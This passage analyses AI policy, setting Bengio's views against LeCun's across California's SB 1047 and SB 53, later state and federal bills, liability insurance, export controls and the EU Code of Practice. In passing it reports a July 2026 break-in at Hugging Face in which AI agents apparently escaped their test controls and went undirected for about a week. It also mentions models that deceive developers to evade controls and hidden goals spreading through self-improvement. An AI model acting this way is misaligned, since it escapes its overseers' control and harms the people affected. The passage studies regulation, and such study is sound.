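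The letter predicted that it would become more evident "within a year" that weakening the bill was a mistake. The prediction was too early for biology, since the laboratory trial in summer 2025 found no clear advantage for novices with LLMs. The evidence on hacking became much stronger, but mostly in 2026.

Bengio (2024) answered Li directly in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. She had argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse. Bengio replied that society expects makers of cars, appliances and buildings to meet safety rules, and that the bill left AI developers free to choose their own methods.

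He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but said it isn't good in all circumstances. He cited an openly released model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. The terms of use forbade this, but nobody could withdraw the model. He concluded that a democratic process should decide how much risk is acceptable, not whichever company was "most reckless or overconfident".

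His example shows that a release can't be undone, but not that SB 1047 would have helped, because the bill applied only to much larger models and much bigger disasters.

### LeCun's case against it

On 12 July, LeCun wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", in a post endorsing an argument by Andrew Ng, who also holds the tool view (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

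LeCun worried more about startups and universities than about Meta. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he said, as quoted in Lovely's *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). He reasoned that startups and universities build on models that large companies publish, so a law that made those companies afraid to publish would hurt the smaller groups even if they never trained a covered model themselves.

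The bill's supporters often replied that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million. That addresses the claim that startups would face heavy paperwork, but not LeCun's point about what startups depend on.

In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, warning of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and easier access to biological weapons. LeCun responded that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do, according to VentureBeat. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and too much faith in how fast their employers could make progress. The events of 2026 suggest that, on hacking at least, the employees judged the pace of progress better than he did.

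The veto letter contains little argument, but some of its 228 signatories added comments. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, feared that "reasonable care" would discourage new safety methods, because the safest legal strategy would be to copy everyone else. The bill's text gives this concern some support, since courts would have had to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models.

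That comparison could be particularly hard on open developers. A closed service can monitor its users and ban the dangerous ones, so a court might consider an open developer less careful just because it couldn't do the same. The bill also listed other factors and made none conclusive, which left the question to judges.

### How liability could deter a useful release

Suppose a company would gain $1 million in goodwill by publishing a model, and everyone else would gain $50 million (all numbers are invented). A catastrophe would do $500 million of damage. If it happened, there would be a 50 percent chance that a court would find the company careless and make it pay for the damage plus a $12 million penalty.

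| Chance of catastrophe | Total benefit | Expected harm | Company's expected bill | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $51 million | $5 million | $2.6 million | Publish |
| 20% | $51 million | $100 million | $51.2 million | Withhold |

If the company is liable, it withholds both models, because even the smaller bill exceeds its $1 million gain. If it isn't liable, it publishes both. Either way, it makes the right decision about only one of them.

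This is the best argument for LeCun's prediction. A company that gives its weights away receives only a small part of the benefit, so a modest legal risk can outweigh it. A closed service earning $1 billion would readily accept the same risk. Bengio can use the same table to show why a company with no liability would publish a model that does more harm than good.

Clearer rules would reduce the problem. If the company knew which precautions would satisfy a court and took them, its expected cost for the safer model could fall below $1 million, and it would publish the model. SB 1047 gave the state agency until 1 January 2027 to issue guidance.

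### The belief behind each clause

LeCun and Bengio did not publish a clause-by-clause debate, but most of the disputed clauses depend on a fairly specific belief:

| Clause | More attractive if you think | Less attractive if you think |
|---|---|---|
| Duties based on training compute and cost | Very large models can be dangerous whatever their intended use | Danger depends on the application |
| No release at unreasonable risk | A published model could help someone cause a catastrophe | Models add little to what attackers already have |
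| Care over modified copies | Developers can foresee what others will do with the weights | Only the person who modifies a model can prevent the harm |
| Annual audits | Outsiders can already judge whether a model is safe | The science of AI safety is too young |
| Harm by autonomous models | Agents may soon do serious harm that nobody requested | Such systems are far off, or good engineering will contain them |

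LeCun's belief that AI can be kept under control is relevant mainly to the last row. Someone could share it and still support the ban on risky releases because they worry about misuse.

The table omits the shutdown duty because little was left to dispute once Wiener had limited it to model copies the developer controls. The whistleblower clause drew much less criticism than the rest of the bill, perhaps because it is useful whether or not the next model is dangerous.

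OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, considered the requirements premature, Kohler reports. She wanted lawmakers to deal first with demonstrable problems such as misinformation and discrimination.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that the state had no role in solving it.

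His main objection was to the thresholds. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks.

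Addressing these two complaints would require different laws. California would have to regulate more developers to deal with small but dangerous models, whereas to focus on high-risk settings it would have to regulate uses, as LeCun prefers. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, without choosing between the two approaches.

The governor vetoed the bill, as LeCun wanted, but he shared only part of LeCun's reasoning. His veto message never mentions open source, which was LeCun's central complaint.

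The concern about small models was reasonable, because some specialised biology tools have high potential for misuse and need far less computing power than a frontier LLM. But it justified adding another trigger, such as measured capability, rather than leaving the largest models uncovered in the meantime.

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's text, and Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) gives its maximum penalty.

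| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet the duty of reasonable care | Developer writes its own, publishes it and must follow it |
| Release | Barred at unreasonable risk | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
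| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Annual independent audit | Developer explains how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

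California kept the threshold that Newsom had criticised and dropped the ban on risky releases. SB 53's only response to his point about small models is a statement that they may need further legislation.

The difference is large for an open developer. SB 53 counts publishing weights for others to use or modify as deployment, so the developer has to publish a report but doesn't have to show that modified copies will be safe. A coalition with less than $500 million in revenue has even lighter duties, which addresses much of Jernite's objection.

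SB 53 added one duty that fits Bengio's concerns about agents, requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But it defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 1047's definition might well have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in would more plausibly fall under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, though it is debatable whether it met that clause's other conditions.

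New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, with some changes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. It restores the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

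Illinois's SB 315 brings back an audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will have to judge compliance using methods that SB 1047's critics considered too immature.

### Has SB 53 harmed open models?

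SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and it has not ended open release in the United States. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model in December 2026 matched a closed model from June, so the open model almost certainly came out after the law took effect.

One model can't show whether the law discouraged other releases. A better test would compare how many developers with models above 10²⁶ operations published their weights before and after January 2026. It would also have to separate the law's effect from commercial reasons for keeping weights private, which may well be stronger than fear of a $1 million penalty.

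Even a good result for SB 53 would be little evidence for or against LeCun's prediction about SB 1047. He expected companies to stop publishing their models because they might be liable for what others did with them, and SB 53 imposes no such liability. The Illinois audits will test one of the SB 1047 clauses that opponents feared, but no state law described here would test its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

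## What would Bengio have governments do?

Bengio called SB 1047 the bare minimum, and the state laws that followed it require less. He has wanted much stricter rules since at least July 2023, when he urged US senators to introduce licensing. He has since also called for compulsory insurance and a legal way for companies to slow down together.

### From licences to insurance

In his 2023 testimony, Bengio named four things that determine how much harm an AI system can do, and suggested rules for each:

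| Factor | Some of his proposals |
|---|---|
| Who has access to it | Licences for companies and people who work with highly capable systems |
| Whether it does what people intend | Independent audits, and strict rules or bans on advanced AI that may develop its own goals, until there is clear evidence of safety |
| How intelligent it is | Registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing |
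| What it can affect | Limits on its use of the internet and specialised tools |

He gave reinforcement learning as an example of a method that can produce such goals. Developers now use it to train nearly all their agents, so a ban would stop much of today's frontier development. He also wanted a global treaty and a UN agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, with trade barriers to pressure countries that ignored the standards.

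That October, before the summit at Bletchley Park, Bengio and some two dozen other experts released a short paper with a policy supplement, Common Dreams reported. It became *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024 with 25 authors. The paper called on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, halt that development if worrying abilities appeared, and require security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. Developers would have to make the case that their plans were safe.

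The paper also proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This partly answers LeCun's complaint that it is too early to regulate, because the strictest duties would never apply if he is right about LLMs. But someone still has to decide which capabilities trigger the rules and measure them reliably.

Bengio later took up the idea of liability insurance for AI developers. In a November 2025 Bluesky post, he called it a potentially "excellent market-based incentive" and "an option worth considering" (Bengio, 2025). This was milder than the Financial Times headline he linked to, which said he was urging governments to force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance. By September 2026, he was asking the UN Security Council to require insurance.

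### The four measures of October 2026

In October 2026, Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had also supported SB 1047, proposed four measures in *The Economist*:

- legal room for AI companies to slow down together
- a ban on autonomous self-improvement above set thresholds until a regulator certifies that it is safe
- liability for developers, with mandatory insurance
- protection for whistleblowers

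The first measure deals with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train a larger model for six months, their customers could accuse them of conspiring to keep a better product off the market. A company that slows down alone avoids this legal risk but loses business to its rivals.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). But Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for the call could be financial, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending money so fast. A joint pause could make the world safer even if the companies' motives are selfish. It could also protect them from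 competition, so an antitrust exemption should cover only limits on training and testing, not prices, and a public agency should approve each agreement.

The second measure is about AI that does AI research. Bengio considers it absurd for companies to race to have AI models design their successors when they can't trust the current ones. If each model builds a better one without human approval, a hidden goal in the first could spread to later models faster than people can check them.

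Setting the threshold is the hard part, because AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories. Governments could allow a model to write a training program that an engineer reviews, but forbid it to choose the experiments, start the training and deploy the result on its own. Most real cases will fall between these two.

A broader federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar faces the same difficulty. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban. Bengio's measure is narrower because it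 targets one activity and lets a regulator approve it, but a poorly defined threshold would invite the same objection.

Both the ban and the whistleblower rule apply to work that outsiders can't see. In October 2025, nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Bengio and Charlotte Stix warned in TIME about models that companies use internally. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) raise the same concern in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, based on the summer's incidents, most of which a rule on public release would not have covered. They cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

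Employees are often the only people who could warn the public about such work, so Bengio's fourth measure is useful as well as fairly easy to adopt. But it is in tension with his advice in the same month that researchers who put safety first should leave the frontier companies. If they all leave, there may be no employees left who want to report dangerous work.

### Who pays for a catastrophe?

Liability can be fault-based or strict. Under fault-based liability, a developer pays only if it was careless, so a court has to decide what counts as careful AI development. Strict liability avoids that question, because the developer pays either way. The 2024 paper leaned towards fault-based liability, because it proposed making developers liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent.

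Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $20 billion of damage. More testing would cost the developer $40 million and cut the chance to 0.2 percent (all numbers are invented). Expected damage would fall from $200 million to $40 million, so the testing is clearly worthwhile for society. Whether the developer does it depends on what it expects to pay:

| Rule | Expected payment without testing | Expected payment with testing | Does the developer test? |
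|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fault-based, developer can pay in full | $200 million | 0 | Yes |
| Strict, developer can pay in full | $200 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Strict, developer has only $2 billion | $20 million | $4 million | No |
| Strict, with $10 billion of insurance and the state paying the rest | $100 million | $20 million | Yes |

The fault-based row assumes that a court would accept the testing as reasonable care. The fourth row shows the main argument for compulsory insurance. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so a firm worth $2 billion loses no more in a $20 billion disaster than in a $2 billion one. Testing would save it only $16 million, less than the $40 million the testing costs. Insurance gives the firm a reason to prevent damage it could never pay for, if the insurer can judge the tests and charges less to firms that run them.

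The measure in the last row resembles the original American system for insuring nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor operator had to buy as much private insurance as the market offered, which was $60 million at the time, and the government covered up to another $500 million. Operators later took over most of the government's share, and all of them must now contribute if an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance.

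The act also capped operators' liability, because Congress wanted companies to build reactors and they wouldn't if one accident could ruin them. A nuclear-style scheme for AI could likewise become a subsidy. In the example, taxpayers bear half the expected damage, and the developer has no reason to reduce that half.

Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers above a computing threshold to join a state disaster insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run, priced according to its risk. If the fee in the example covered the state's share, the developer would again face the full $200 million without testing and $40 million with it. But the agency would rely heavily on expert guesses about the odds, because there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate them.

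Private insurers have the same problem. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they are responding by excluding AI risks from their policies. It cites a 2025 Geneva Association study that applied the industry's nine tests of insurability to generative AI, which failed three and was under strain on five more. A law requiring insurance that nobody sells amounts to a ban, so Bengio's measure probably needs a state backstop from the start.

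The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, has published a model bill for strict liability. It would exempt universities, deployers and users, and void any contract that makes them cover a frontier developer's losses. Victims could sue for up to six years after discovering an injury. The exemptions would protect the startups LeCun worries about from direct liability, but a large developer could still decide that publishing weights is too risky.

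Insurance could increase that reluctance. An insurer can limit its losses by requiring a closed service to monitor its users, but it can't do this for published copies. A company that gives its weights away also has no sales to cover the premium. Compulsory insurance might therefore end the open release of the most capable American models, even if the law didn't mention open weights. That would be good if a model could start a pandemic, but bad if it were fairly safe and insurers just didn't know how to price its risks.

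### Where Bengio accepts open weights

None of these proposals would ban open weights in general. In his 2023 testimony, Bengio proposed limiting access to source code and trained models only "beyond a critical threshold of competency". Anyone could publish code and models below that threshold, and people or organisations with a licence could still use the restricted ones.

Bengio has kept to this distinction. In another post in November 2025, he wrote that open-weight models create risks beyond those of closed ones, and that developers need safeguards designed for open models so that people can keep benefiting from them. He shared a paper describing 16 unsolved problems in making such models safe. Two months later, at Davos, he said open models were doing more good than harm.

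His position therefore depends on what a model can do, but he hasn't given a precise threshold. A model that can design a pandemic virus is an easy case for him, while GLM-5.3, which is useful to both attackers and defenders, is much harder. Bengio would leave such decisions to a regulator, but LeCun doubts that a regulator would be permissive enough.

A licence could cover training a model, using it or publishing its weights. In his 2023 testimony, Bengio also proposed licensing individuals, just as only a few people are allowed to fly passenger jets. Controls on training and access could still work if foreign companies publish their models, because these controls prevent accidents inside the licensed company. The July break-in came from an American company's own tests, so better control of those tests would have been useful whatever models Chinese companies had released.

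The effect of a licence to publish weights depends much more on what foreigners do. An American regulator could refuse to let OpenAI publish a model that is good at hacking, but attackers could download a similar one from China a few months later. The refusal would give defenders those extra months, but it would also push honest users towards Chinese models. The regulator could forbid American websites from hosting dangerous foreign weights, but a ransomware gang would find them elsewhere.

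### Can the law stop someone publishing weights?

Export controls are an obvious legal tool, and the US government used them in June 2026 to keep foreigners from accessing Anthropic's newest models. They work better for closed models than for open ones because US export rules generally don't cover technology and software that is already freely available to the public.

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The US government could try to control publication as a form of export, because anyone abroad can download the files, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be an obstacle.

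The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to publish encryption code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour. They held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it is published, which courts rarely allow. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

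The next year, however, a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict what the program did rather than what it expressed. This reasoning seems to fit weights better than the reasoning in the encryption cases. People read source code to learn from it, but hardly anyone reads a model's billions of weights, and almost everyone who downloads them wants to run the model.

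Even so, the government would probably have to show that its rule served an important purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary. A rule limited to models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than one covering every model above a computing threshold. Foreign releases would weaken the government's case, because a judge could reasonably ask what a ban achieves if people can download an equally dangerous Chinese model.

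### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties for companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

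| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with an annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Also let a licensed outside body assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

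The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law discussed here contains such an emergency power. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding of danger. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

An emergency order could also block the release of a model's weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, and releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. To block a release, the secretary would have to issue the order before publication and keep renewing it for as long as the danger lasted.

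The bill would also have covered the July break-in more clearly than SB 53 did, because it makes "loss of control" a reportable incident even if no one is killed or injured. It is less certain that the secretary could have used the emergency power, because that requires a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The main difference between Bengio's proposals and the bill is the burden of proof. Bengio wants developers to show that a system is safe before training it, while the bill lets them proceed and requires the secretary to justify any order to stop. The standards differ too. The outside bodies would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a useful enough model could pass despite a substantial risk. That is hard to reconcile with Bengio's statement that no level of catastrophic risk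 is acceptable.

The summary from Trahan's office lists no new liability, insurance or whistleblower rule. The bill would bar states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for frontier AI, a provision aimed at SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. It would preserve laws that apply generally, so victims could probably still sue for negligence.

Congress may not enact what Bengio proposes. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

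Bengio has also supported California's SB 813, which takes a quite different approach. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer could have used it as a defence if sued over injuries or property damage. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private assessors but requires the largest firms to use them.

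The defence in SB 813 would encourage companies to get certified, and expert certifiers could update their standards faster than lawmakers could change the law. But the defence weakens the effect of liability that Bengio wants from insurance, since a certified company might not have to pay for the harm it causes. Certifiers would also compete for customers, and a lenient test might be the easiest way to attract them. Bengio's support for the bill suggests he is more flexible about methods than his call for licences implies.

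### Innovation and regulatory capture

LeCun and many companies object that rules like these slow down useful AI. The objection is most convincing against a licence to train, because every covered developer has to wait, including those with harmless models. A regulator also gets more blame for approving a model that causes a disaster than for delaying one that leads to a cure, so it will tend to be too cautious. Bengio's 2023 testimony does little to address this concern, since he wanted more scrutiny than the drug, transport or nuclear industries face.

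The objection is much weaker against whistleblower protection and incident reports, which don't delay anyone's research. Insurance falls in between, because a developer can proceed as soon as it buys coverage. Bengio can also reduce the burden by limiting who has to comply. A startup that spends $5 million on a model would be far below the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

LeCun also worries about regulatory capture. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which gives his worry some weight. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and it would gain from a single federal law that overrides stricter state rules. But the act puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, so it is a poor way to keep out small competitors. OpenAI's support is better evidence that it finds the act tolerable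 than that it wrote the act to protect itself.

A licence carries a greater risk of capture, because a regulator that listens mostly to existing firms can refuse new ones. Bengio recognised this risk in 2023 and proposed that a substantial share of licence holders should have to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good. This would add some public-interest laboratories to the industry, but it wouldn't make the regulator independent. The FRONTIER Act would address independence more directly by requiring its outside assessors to disclose their funding and prove their independence from AI companies.

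### China

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) states American politicians' most common objection, which is that any move to slow US companies could give China an advantage. The best Chinese open models are only a few months behind, so if only American companies paused for six months, they might lose the lead.

Audits, insurance and incident reports would take far less time than that. The objection applies mainly to a joint slowdown and the ban on self-improvement, which work only if they delay progress. Bengio's answer is an international agreement. He told Transformer that rivals have managed nuclear risks, which shows they can cooperate on a shared danger. The governments of China and the United States both need AI to obey them, so each has a selfish reason to prevent a loss of control, even in the other country.

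An agreement also needs inspection. Inspectors can find a large data centre and perhaps estimate how much computing it uses, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the computers are answering customers' questions or designing a better AI. Open weights are a further difficulty, because Chinese companies gain customers and influence by publishing their models and may see no reason to stop.

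Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 other scientists made a more modest request in an open letter released on 13 October. As Riehl reports, they want an international body to set common standards for containing AI during tests and to keep a record of failures. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would also regulate the release of models. Countries could start with the scientists' version without agreeing on open weights or on how dangerous AI is, because even a government that agrees with LeCun about leaky sandboxes would want to know when a foreign company's agents had escaped from one.

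## How did the dispute play out over the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

The European Union has binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those who break them. LeCun signed an open letter against an early version of these rules. Bengio helped write the code describing how developers can comply with the final version.

### From uses to models

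The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 was close to the tool view. It banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, put strict duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and left most others almost unregulated. The Commission's *AI Act* page still describes the law as risk-based rules on "specific uses of AI".

A model like the one behind ChatGPT doesn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write poems and sort job applications. In June 2023, the European Parliament therefore adopted a version with duties for developers of "foundation models", then the common name for general-purpose models.

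More than 150 executives protested at the end of that month, as Krempl and Hahn reported in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. Their open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists LeCun as a signatory affiliated with Meta and New York University. The three founders of Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, also signed. The signatories complained that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped organise the letter, told Reuters that Parliament had switched from regulating risks to regulating a technology.

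The letter doesn't mention open source, although that is LeCun's main concern elsewhere. Its signatories worried that innovative companies would leave Europe and that it would fall behind the United States.

The signatories also accepted more regulation than LeCun usually does. They wrote that safety testing before new models are released and a duty of care in developing them "must be enforced". A year later, LeCun opposed SB 1047, which contained similar duties. He could answer that the signatories wanted only broad principles in the law, with an expert body to adapt them, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue. He may also have disagreed with parts of a letter he signed with 150 others. Even so, he signed a letter supporting a duty that applies to developers regardless of what their customers do.

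In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties. In December the two sides settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

### Two tiers of duties

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists loss of control among these risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents.

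The open-source exemption applies only in the lower tier, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The main duties are:

| Duty | Closed model, lower tier | Open-source model, lower tier | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
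| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is fairly modest. It saves an open developer two sets of paperwork, and publishing the model already discloses some of the same information.

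To qualify as open-source under the Act, a model's developer must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and share the model freely. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails this test if it requires large companies to get separate permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires that of any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Llama 3.1 therefore does not qualify, even though its weights are public.

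### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in California's SB 1047 was ten times higher. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times as many operations as the EU threshold, but well below the number in SB 1047.

Many useful open models are below both. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach the EU threshold only if its developer trained it on

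$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times (27 \times 10^{9})} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens}$$

That is 62 trillion tokens, about four times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

A model above the threshold is only presumed to belong in the upper tier. Its developer can try to show that it is an exception, and the Commission can move a smaller model into the upper tier if its capabilities or reach justify that. The Commission's power to do so partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about small models.

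The guidelines also address LeCun's worry about startups that build on other people's models. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than an ordinary startup could afford. But startups still depend on large companies' willingness to publish their models, which the upper tier could affect.

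### The code that Bengio helped to write

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. That detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists him as one of the three chairs who, with six vice-chairs, drafted the safety and security chapter.

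That chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires each developer to write a safety framework before it releases a model. The framework must define levels of risk, explain which levels are acceptable and estimate when a future model will reach the next level.

In an invented example, a developer might define three levels of hacking ability. A level 1 model can explain known flaws, a level 2 model can turn a published security fix into a working attack, and a level 3 model can break into a company's network without human help. If tests put a new model at level 2, the developer has to add the protections its framework prescribes for that level and assess the model again. The developer may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

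The developer must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout development. It must also give an unredacted copy of the framework to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer may have to review the framework after a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. OpenAI's July break-in could therefore have required several companies to review their frameworks.

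The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This covers more than a model resisting shutdown. OpenAI could shut down its agents in July, but for about a week it was not reliably directing them.

Bengio's influence is clear in a recital on the precautionary principle, under which developers should take future progress into account where the evidence is incomplete. But the Code is milder than his proposals. It requires no licence, and developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they must justify them. Bengio had objected to leaving this choice to companies when he defended SB 1047. His objection has less force here because the AI Office can challenge a lax framework, but companies still make the first judgement.

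### How the Code treats open weights

The Code doesn't forbid a developer to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk, but it requires protections that suit the method of release and withstand attempts to remove them, including further training. A closed service can meet this requirement partly by filtering requests and banning users. An open model at level 2 in the example would need protections that survive in copies anyone can modify, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. The developer might therefore have to conclude that publication was unacceptable, much as it might have under SB 1047.

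Open models also reduce one of the duties on developers of closed models. A developer does not have to follow the Code's rules against theft for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, because a thief would gain little. Since the best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, the exception could soon cover many closed models.

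A developer of a published model must also keep monitoring its risks. It can't watch private copies, so it has to rely mostly on security reports and outside researchers. The upper tier imposes the same duties on open and closed developers, but open developers will find some of them harder to meet.

### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025, Meta announced that it wouldn't sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* adds that he thought the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies.

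Kaplan had a point about scope, because the Act itself doesn't mention risk levels or forecasts of future capabilities. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says companies that sign get more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Meta still has to obey the Act, and without the Code it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are sufficient to comply.

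LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, but his signature on the 2023 letter is better evidence of his view than a colleague's statement. Kaplan's warning about European companies does resemble LeCun's argument that SB 1047 would hurt startups that depend on published models.

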